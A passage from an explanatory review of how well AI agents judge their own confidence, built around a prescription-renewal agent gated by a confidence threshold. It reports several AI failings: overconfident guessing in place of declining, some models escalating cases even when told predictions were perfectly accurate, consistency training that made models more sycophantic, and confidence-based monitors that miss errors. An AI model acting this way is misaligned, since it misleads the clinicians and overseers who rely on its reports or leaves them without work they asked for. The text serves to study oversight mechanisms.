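With *τ* at 90%, the measure is 6% here. Tahermazandarani and colleagues use it because a confident wrong answer can mislead a clinician. If *τ* is the gate's threshold, the measure counts exactly the errors that get through the gate. But a model that never reported more than 80% confidence would score zero, so the figure means little without the coverage.

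### Why calibration alone isn't a safeguard

An agent that succeeds on 35% of requests and reports 35% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Yet its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no better than guessing at telling successes from failures. Out of 1,000 requests, a gate set at 35% or lower would let through all 650 failures, and a higher one would block all 350 successes along with them.

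Another agent with the same success rate might state 95% confidence whenever it is right and 85% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE would be very poor, at 0.57, and its Brier score would be 0.47, about twice as bad as the constant agent's 0.23. But its AUROC would be 1, so a gate at 90% would stop every failure and let every success through.

The clinic could correct this agent's numbers by recalibration, which uses past results to convert stated confidence into observed success rates. Here 95% would become 100%, and 85% would become 0%. Recalibration can't help the constant agent in this way, because that agent has only one number to convert. If only calibration is reported, recalibration can hide the difference between these cases. Lin and colleagues recalibrated one small model's forecasts and got a calibration error below 0.001, but the new forecasts were nearly constant and barely helped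 predict which runs would fail.

A good overall AUROC can also hide a type of case in which confidence is misleading. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a small model distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from the cognitive effects of depression in invented cases. The overall AUROC was 0.88. But in the nine trials of moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, the model was right only 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. These percentages are rough because there were so few trials. A clinic would still want separate results for groups such as patients with kidney disease, because a gate could work well for everyone else and fail for them.

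### The threshold for the action gate

The gate's threshold depends on the costs of acting and escalating. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, *L* the cost of a wrong action and *h* the cost of escalation. A right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, while escalating always costs *h*. The agent should act only when

(1 − *p*) × *L* ≤ *h*

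Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* ≥ 1 − *h* / *L*

If a wrong renewal costs 50 times as much as a clinician's review, then *h* = 1, *L* = 50 and the threshold is 98%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated. The threshold is lower when mistakes cost less. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of a wrong routing at five times that of a manual review, which gives a threshold of 80%.

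This matches the 2% rule based on Yao and colleagues' scoring. That rule used a ratio of 49 instead of 50 because a missed escalation saves one review.

This derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from escalating is *h* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *h* / *L*. The threshold is 97% for a clinician who is right 99% of the time and 88% for a rushed clinician who is right only 90% of the time, since escalating to the rushed clinician prevents fewer mistakes. A clinic should probably fix the rushed reviews before it lowers the threshold.

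A wrong renewal also does more harm to some patients than to others. If a wrong renewal for someone with failing kidneys is 500 times as bad as a review, the confidence threshold for that patient is 99.8%.

A scaffold can apply the threshold as a fixed rule, but some designs leave the decision to the model. In those designs, the clinic has to measure the threshold the model uses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and finding the accuracy at which they escalated half the time. This threshold ranged from about 53% to over 100% across models, meaning that some would escalate most cases even if told the predictions were perfectly accurate.

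### Overconfidence at the top of the scale

A 98% threshold uses only the top of the confidence scale, so errors there matter most. If an agent's reported confidence is too high by *μ*, a threshold set at *τ* is really a threshold of *τ* − *μ*. For example, if reported confidence is eight points too high, a 98% threshold lets through cases with only a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests. It states 98% confidence for 100 of them but gets 10 of those wrong, which costs 500. It gives the other 900 lower, perfectly calibrated scores, and the gate sends these to clinicians at a cost of 900. The total is 1,400, whereas sending every request to a clinician would cost 1,000. The clinic would be better off without the agent, yet the ECE is only 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, which looks excellent.

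Grouping reports into the usual ten equal bins can completely hide errors in reported confidence. In the 90% to 100% bin, for example, reports of 91% that are too low can offset reports of 99% that are too high. A clinic with a 98% threshold should therefore check separately how often reports above 98% are correct. Even if all of them were correct, the clinic would need 149 cases to rule out a true error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05).

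A high threshold is even harder to use when confidence scores bunch together. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models given a simple prompt state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If the renewal agent stated 99% for almost everything, a gate at 98% would stop almost nothing, and a gate at 99.5% would stop almost everything. Recalibration would show that the agent wasn't right 99% of the time when it stated 99%, but it couldn't separate the good renewals from the bad ones with the same score.

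### Measuring confidence over many steps

These measures were built for single answers, and a renewal takes many steps. A report of 90% confidence halfway through could mean that the latest step is probably right or that the whole renewal will probably succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for measuring the chance of eventual success, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Many routes can lead to a good result, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

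Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't reliably give the right confidence for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin toss, but it can also happen in a clinic. Suppose two steps both succeed if the agent has opened the right patient's record, which it does half the time, and both fail otherwise. Reporting 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but both steps succeed 50% of the time. If one step instead succeeded exactly when the other failed, the product would still be 25%, but the true chance of completing both would be zero.

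For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed about 86% of the time (0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09). Multiplying the two probabilities as if the steps were independent gives 81%, which is too low. Overconfidence makes the estimate too high. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 98% of the time but the agent states 99%, the product is 82%, while the true rate is 67%. These two errors can partly cancel, so a product that matches the real success rate doesn't prove that the step reports are accurate.

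Combining reports from different stages of a task can hide errors too. For example, an agent might report 70% confidence at the first step of 100 runs, 80% of which succeed, and at the last step of 100 other runs, 60% of which succeed. Together, the reports look perfectly calibrated, although the agent is overconfident just before it acts. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in all four combinations of model and task they tested. They recommend reporting the gap between confidence and success rate at each stage, with its plus or minus sign, so that opposite errors can't cancel.

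A confidence score may also reflect little more than how long a run has lasted. Stuck agents tend to keep going, so long runs fail more often, and the step count alone can predict failure fairly well. Lin and colleagues therefore compare confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends.

Sampling at every step of a long task takes many model calls. For example, 10 samples at each of 20 steps take 200 calls. Rerunning the whole task may be impossible if it has real effects, so the clinic can't measure agreement by sending the same prescription ten times.

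Even a perfectly calibrated forecast for the whole task isn't enough to decide when someone should step in. The threshold 1 − *h* / *L* assumes that escalation prevents the harm, which may not be true later in a task. Lin and colleagues use intervention advantage, a measure from earlier work. It is the expected value of the outcome if someone intervenes now minus the expected value if the agent continues.

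Suppose a prescription renewal has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong renewal does 50 units of harm, and the burden of a review is equivalent to 1 unit. A review that catches any mistake before the agent sends the renewal prevents an expected 5 units of harm, for a net benefit of 4. Once the patient has started the tablets, a review might prevent only a tenth of that harm. Its net benefit is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even though the agent's confidence is still 90%.

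## Whether models know when an answer or a reasoning step is wrong

The first premise of the safety argument is that the model has some signal separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The action gate depends on this premise, whatever threshold a clinic sets. Researchers usually test this premise on exam questions, because they know the right answers in advance and the model needs no tools or plan.

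*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) shaped much of this research. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) credits it with distinguishing two tasks. In the first, called P(True), the model judges an answer it has already written. In the second, called P(IK) for "I know", the model predicts, before trying to answer, whether it knows the answer. The renewal agent does the first when it rereads a finished decision, and the second when it estimates whether it can handle a patient with a transplanted kidney. According to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed that the confidence models express when answering questions could roughly match their accuracy. Later researchers have asked what such estimates are based on.

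### Confidence that tracks consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Most of the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so their mistakes mostly reflected missing knowledge rather than a bad plan.

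For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers from the probabilities the model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the right option. Output consistency was how strongly the model favoured one option over the rest, whether or not it was right:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option on a four-option question and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

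Before training, the models' stated predictions barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training, and it improved for every model and dataset. Some of this gain may come from measuring differently, since the first figure is based on numbers the models wrote as text and the second on a trained probe. The trained networks could also no longer answer the questions, so a clinic would have to run a trained network alongside the original model.

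Despite the 0.73, there was a problem with what the models learned. On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high even when it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

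The same model did much better in arithmetic, where its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test questions came from separate specialities such as ophthalmology. To check, they tested every model on every dataset. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training set, the more confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy, although the relationship was only moderately strong.

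Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to third-person and first-person knowledge. Someone who has seen a doctor's past cases may learn that the doctor is weak on kidney disease, and a model can learn something similar about itself from examples. This third-person knowledge is accurate but limited to the areas the examples cover. The first-person signal is how settled the model is on an answer. It is available for any question, but it can't distinguish knowledge from a firmly held mistake.

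The renewal agent might make such a mistake by dating every blood test by the day the result arrived. It would then renew the prescription on every rerun, with high confidence. The clinic could train a probe on its own past cases, which should make confidence track accuracy for similar patients. But when a new laboratory joined the feed, the probe might go back to tracking consistency, and the clinic couldn't tell from the scores.

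The researchers doubt that any training can remove this limit, since a model has no direct access to the truth and may have absorbed false statements from its training text as firmly as true ones. They also argue informally that if a system has *n* bits of capacity and uses *m* of them for knowledge, a full account of its limits must describe all *n* bits but fit into the remaining *n* − *m*. This argument shows at most that a system can't have complete self-knowledge. A clinic needs to know far less, for example that the model is unreliable on transplant patients. Storing that fact takes very little space, although someone still has to discover it.

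Consistency is also a more reliable sign of correctness in better models. When a model is strong in a subject, its answers are mostly consistent because they are right, so consistency can rank them well on average. Checking consistency doesn't catch errors the model repeats every time, and these may make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

### A more favourable result

The near-zero correlation before training doesn't hold for every model. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) gave 20 larger commercial models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. Across 270,900 responses, those with the highest confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. Godoy concludes that the scores are good enough for "risk-sensitive applications" and can show people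 which answers to check.

That conclusion is too strong to serve as a prescription. The best model was right on 94.6% of all the questions, so for that model, 90% accuracy on its most confident answers would be no improvement. The exams are public and date back as far as 1981, and Godoy warns that models may have seen the questions in training. Self-assessment is easiest when a model has memorised the answer, because the answer is then both consistent and right.

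Pooling answers from different models can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose a strong model is right 94% of the time and always reports a confidence of 9, while a weak one is right 60% of the time and always reports 6. Neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet when their answers are plotted together, higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, and the calibration looks excellent. Mixing subjects can have the same effect within one model. The models in Godoy's test averaged 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics, so a model could look well calibrated just by being less confident about mathematics. Such confidence scores would help a clinic decide which kinds of request to give an agent, but not which of two similar renewals to hold back.

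### Training a model to know its limits

Yang and colleagues trained models to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of stating a number. The models had to decide before attempting the question. The study used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. To establish which questions each model could solve, the researchers had it attempt every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, since guessing works more often there.

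The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the correct choice, sometimes with a written rationale. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own rationale and choice, then receives +1 if the choice is correct and −1 if it isn't. The researchers scored the choices with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and averages performance on solvable and unsolvable questions, so a model can't do well by always making the same choice. Reinforcement learning raised scores in maths from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89. The gains in science were smaller, from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69.

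Training a model to judge its own abilities can change those abilities. Models that learned only to output the correct choice kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, whereas reinforcement learning left problem-solving ability almost unchanged. If a model learns to answer "I can solve this" but loses the ability to solve the problem, its answer becomes wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each model's choices with what it could do after training.

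A model can delegate about the right share of questions but choose the wrong ones. One fine-tuned version of a 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of maths questions itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions to solve or delegate were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question. The version trained with reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

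A clinic would need a stricter definition of success than these. In the maths tests, a model was correct to attempt a problem if it solved it once in five attempts, whereas the renewal agent gets one attempt per patient. The trained choice of whether to attempt a problem also did little better than simply checking whether several answers agreed. In one comparison it scored 0.80, against 0.78 for sampling five full answers. Its main advantage was that it needed only about 151 tokens per question. The similar scores would fit the findings of Yax and colleagues if the training had mainly taught the model to predict how consistent its answers would be.

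Another approach trains the confidence report. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, have the model write several responses to the same question and attach a confidence score to every sentence. They estimate its underlying confidence from how far the responses agree, and reward scores that come close to that estimate. The model then predicts what share of its scores were close. If its prediction is *F*(predicted) and the true share is *F*(actual), the quality of this self-judgement is

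*Z* = 1 − (*F*(predicted) − *F*(actual))²

When a response has better-than-average confidence scores, the training multiplies the reward signal for those scores by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is higher when the model more accurately predicts how many of its scores will be close. A model that predicts 90% will be close when only 60% are gets a multiplier of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. This difference is small, but the researchers report that their method improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. It also worked on tasks outside the single training dataset.

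This training mostly helps with the second premise, that a model reports its signal truthfully. The reward includes terms for correct answers and for matching confidence to actual success, but it mainly favors agreement with the model's own responses. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get the maximum reward for agreement by stating 100% confidence. The training can make a model's confident tone sincere, but that wouldn't stop the renewal agent from misdating a blood test.

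### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Leading commercial models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

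hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part. In autumn 2026, it listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The firm also measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

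A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The benchmark's net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, gives a fuller picture. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combining these scores with the hallucination rates gives a rough breakdown of 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
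|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 more questions right and about 130 more wrong. That might be a reasonable trade for a quiz, but a clinic that considers a wrong renewal 50 times as bad as a review would much prefer the model that declines.

A model that guesses may have a warning signal and answer anyway, which would be a failure of the third premise, that a warning leads to the right action. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge suggests that much of the earlier guessing came from a habit of answering. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that the habit has returned, because Artificial Analysis removed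 the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' scores.

The test is also harder than an agent's usual situation because the model has to answer from memory. It may guess about a drug interaction that the renewal agent could look up, if the agent recognises that it needs to.

According to Yax and colleagues' summary, Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute the habit to training and evaluation that reward models for always producing an answer, which encourages them to invent one when they lack the information. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or blank one. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while a blank scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves the expected score, so developers who select models by such scores will tend to select ones that guess.

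A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing pays only when

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must exceed *k* / (1 + *k*). Artificial Analysis subtracts one point, so a model that maximised its net score would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure. To make 98% the break-even point, a wrong answer would have to lose 49 points. Even a model trained to do perfectly on this benchmark would therefore guess far too readily for the clinic.

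When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest score was 13 then and 54 a year later, on harder questions. The rise is consistent with developers having started to reward models for abstaining, although better knowledge also raises the score.

The incentive account explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not the consistent errors that Yax and colleagues found. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't remove those errors, because a model with no sign that it is wrong would still answer.

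### Errors in the middle of a solution

An agent also needs to identify which step went wrong. Developers increasingly use scaffolds that collect a confidence score after every reasoning step, so that software can determine whether to continue or go back. Theron tested whether those scores fall when a model makes a mistake.

The experiment used four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. They made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, the model gave one confidence rating for that step and another for all the work so far being right. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, so that the errors didn't come from problems beyond its ability.

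Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first faulty step in each solution without seeing the confidence scores. In a trial on 100 solutions with known errors, it picked the exact step in 85 and came within one step in 94. Theron checked 30 of the experiment's own solutions by hand and agreed with the model's choice on 28.

This process produced 2,017 solutions with errors. At the first faulty step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models showed such a drop at no more than 1.6% of their errors.

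The model's ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, when Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution. A solution counts as off track from its first error onwards, so later steps are more likely to be faulty and the comparison has to control for position. Step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, so a scaffold would have detected faulty steps better by counting steps than by asking the model.

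The models' confidence in a whole solution also didn't reflect the combined uncertainty of its steps. If each step score takes the earlier steps as correct, confidence in the whole solution should equal the product of the scores so far. Instead, the models scored the whole solution almost the same as the latest step. At the first error, Qwen's confidence in the solution was on average nine points higher than the product of its step scores.

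Theron also looked for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model's confidence drops briefly after an error and then recovers unusually fast, but did not find one. There were only 53 suitable drops across all four models, so the main finding was how rarely the models expressed any doubt.

### What happens when doubt comes from outside

The same models recovered from errors more often when their confidence scores were replaced with a low one. Theron cut solutions off just after the first faulty step, replaced the model's confidence scores with either 95% or 10%, and let it continue. The false 10% score did not indicate what was wrong, but the share of solutions that reached the right answer was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with it than with the 95% score. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if confidence was below 50%. With that instruction and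 the 10% score, Phi-4 recovered in 38.5% of cases, the highest rate for any model given a 10% score.

The false doubt also harmed correct work, because the models often abandoned good reasoning when Theron inserted 10% after a sound step. The largest drop in solve rate was 22.8 points, for Llama with the added instruction.

Whether a warning helps therefore depends on how often it is justified. If *π* is the share of warnings that point to real errors, warnings help on balance when

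*π* × gain > (1 − *π*) × loss

Rearranging gives a break-even point of loss / (gain + loss). For the runs with the added instruction, Theron's results were:

| Model | Gain after a faulty step | Loss after a correct step | Share of warnings that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81% |
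| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 21% |

If a developer inserted doubt into every solution and 30% of the solutions contained an error, Llama's solve rate would fall by about 11 points, because the losses on correct solutions would outweigh the gains on faulty ones. Phi-4's solve rate would rise by about 4 points, but its figures come from only 25 problems, and its loss on correct steps could be due to chance.

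False alarms become more likely as solutions get longer, so a monitor that looks accurate on single steps can still disrupt many solutions before there is an error to fix. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the first error comes at step six, the chance of a false alarm before that error is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

Earlier research on self-correction fits this pattern. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which Theron cites, found that models struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse when asked to reconsider. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models couldn't locate their own errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues the same year also found that the main bottleneck was finding the error.

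Models also have trouble correcting errors. In Theron's experiment, models told explicitly which step contained an error reached the right answer at most 43% of the time. If the renewal agent suspected that it had misdated a blood test, it might still replace the date with another wrong one, so a warning is better used to escalate the case than to trigger another attempt.

Training may improve both halves of the process. Theron cites Kumar and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning over several turns to teach models to correct themselves. Today's reasoning models also learn to explore and backtrack through extensive reinforcement learning. Theron tested four small models that lack that training, and warns that the findings may not extend to reasoning models or much larger ones.

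Reasoning models may do better, since Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors had little effect on them. But a model that resists an earlier error may still not report low confidence when it makes a new one. For the patient with liver disease, most of the recent systems in CliniCARE-Bench were confident in a verdict that the record couldn't support. The guessing rates of 50% and 59% also come from leading models running at maximum effort. These results concern final answers, so they don't show whether a frontier model's confidence falls at the step where it goes wrong.

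### Whether models can observe their own states

Theron leaves open why the scores stayed so high. The models may not have detected the errors, or they may have had some internal sign of trouble that their written scores didn't reflect. Or they may have been biased towards treating a step as sound because they had just written it. To separate these explanations, researchers could show a model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt and ask whether it is right so far. They could also compare the written scores with the token probabilities at the faulty step.

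The second explanation raises the question of whether a model can introspect, meaning access its own internal states. A demanding test is whether it can report something about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from its past answers. A model doesn't pass if it predicts it will do badly on kidney questions because it has done badly on them before, since a clinic could make the same prediction from a record of the model's answers.

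Consistency tracking is a better candidate. Yax and colleagues moved their probe from the end of the network to the middle, before the model computes its output probabilities. The probe could still track consistency, but it largely stopped tracking accuracy. This suggests that the network contains information about how consistent its answer will be before it produces the answer. It doesn't show that the model can use that information unaided, because the researchers trained both the probe and part of the network to extract it.

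Kumaran and colleagues found that models retrieve an internal confidence signal when asked, which is closer to evidence of introspection. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.04 that Yax and colleagues found before training, but Yax's experiment asked for a prediction before the model answered, whereas Kumaran's signal forms while the model answers. Timing can't fully explain the difference, since Theron's models gave their scores after each step and still did little better than chance.

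*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging introspection by behaviour. A model describes itself, and a function compares the description with what the model does. The simplest version returns 0 if they match and −1 if they don't. For example, a clinic could ask the renewal agent whether it would renew lisinopril for a patient whose last kidney test was 14 months ago, then give it 50 such cases in a simulation. If the agent answered "no" but renewed the drug in 12 of them, its self-description would be wrong, regardless of what was happening inside the network.

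A developer can close a gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves by training it either to describe itself more accurately or to behave as it describes. Pres and colleagues see calibration as one case of accurate self-description, and argue that a model able to identify its own failures could use them to improve. This training often needs no answer key, because the developer can compare the model's answers with its self-descriptions.

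The lack of an answer key is also a weakness. A model could become perfectly consistent but useless, for example by predicting that it will decline every question and then declining them all. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training on consistency and correct answers together. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

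An agent that renews prescriptions could report "I date kidney tests by when the result arrived" and do exactly that. It would pass every consistency check and its confidence would stay high, but it would keep renewing prescriptions on the basis of old tests. The report would still be useful, because a clinician who read it would recognise the mistake at once.

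## Whether agents can judge their own work on long tasks

An agent that has worked on a task for an hour has more evidence for judging its work than a model that has just answered an exam question. Its trajectory contains tool results, error messages and abandoned attempts, any of which could show how well the work is going. It also has more to report, because people who weren't watching need to know what it did. The first two premises of the safety argument, that a model has a signal of its mistakes and reports it truthfully, therefore need testing on whole tasks. Most of these tests use programming tasks, where software can check whether the work is correct.

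### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three leading models of late 2025 to predict their own success on 100 programming tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, and needed an average of 107 changed lines across four files. One instance of a model wrote the fix, called a patch. Other instances of the same model then estimated the probability that it would succeed, at three stages:

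- Before the work, the estimator read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it read the trajectory so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the task and the finished patch, and could look around the changed code.

All three models were far too confident, both before and after the work:

| Model | True success rate | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
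|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents were also more often overconfident about failures than underconfident about successes. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. An action gate that relied on these estimates would rarely hold back good work but would let most bad work through.

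Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better for every model, even though the estimator had less information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Seeing the finished patch probably didn't help much.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, with a note that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. Another instance gave 82% after reading a tidy-looking patch, but the patch failed. A renewal agent's well-organised summary could have the same effect on a reviewer if it left out the one uncertain date.

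During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. Its drops were slightly larger in successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

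Claude's results also show that calibration alone can be misleading. Its calibration error was lowest at the halfway point, at 0.19, when its falling average estimate was passing through the right range. But its AUROC at that point was 0.52, so the estimates barely separated successes from failures. Claude's average estimate was 17% when it read an unfinished trajectory, but rose to 61% when it read only the finished patch.

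### Lower confidence or a better signal

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. This reduced the share of failed patches with estimates of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. The bug-first review took 23 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review.

In one case, a patch failed to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and put the patch's chance of success at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer put it at 25% after following the data further and finding that a later function would drop the new identifier.

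A prompt like this can improve the numbers in two ways. It might make the model find real problems, which would lower its confidence mainly in bad patches. Or it might make the model gloomier about everything. When most patches fail and the estimates are too high, subtracting ten points from all of them improves calibration automatically, but it leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged. To tell these effects apart, the researchers measured how far confidence fell on successful and on failed patches:

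| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the drop was uniform, so the prompt added nothing that arithmetic couldn't. A standard method of rescaling, called Platt scaling, converts each estimate *s* into a probability:

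*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*))

The values of *a* and *b* come from past estimates with known outcomes. Rescaling GPT's ordinary reviews in this way gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting and 0.42 for the original estimates. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the estimates barely separate successes from failures, most of the rescaled ones have to stay near 35%, and a gate set at 98% would almost never open.

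For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failed patches, which suggests that the prompt made confidence a better signal, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the effect is real, telling a reviewer to look for bugs is useful, though a clinic would have to check on its own cases whether the instruction does more than lower confidence overall.

The three models' predictions were also unreliable when they agreed. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

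### Why some agents do better at the finish

Other experiments have found a much stronger signal at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web and report their confidence at every step. The final reports averaged an AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities averaged more than 0.60.

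The proposed explanation is that agents keep changing direction. To answer one question, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried one search after another, then jumped to 85% when it opened a page about Francis Bartels, the right answer. The low reports described searches that the agent was about to abandon. On the benchmark that included this question, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average run did so 8.5 times.

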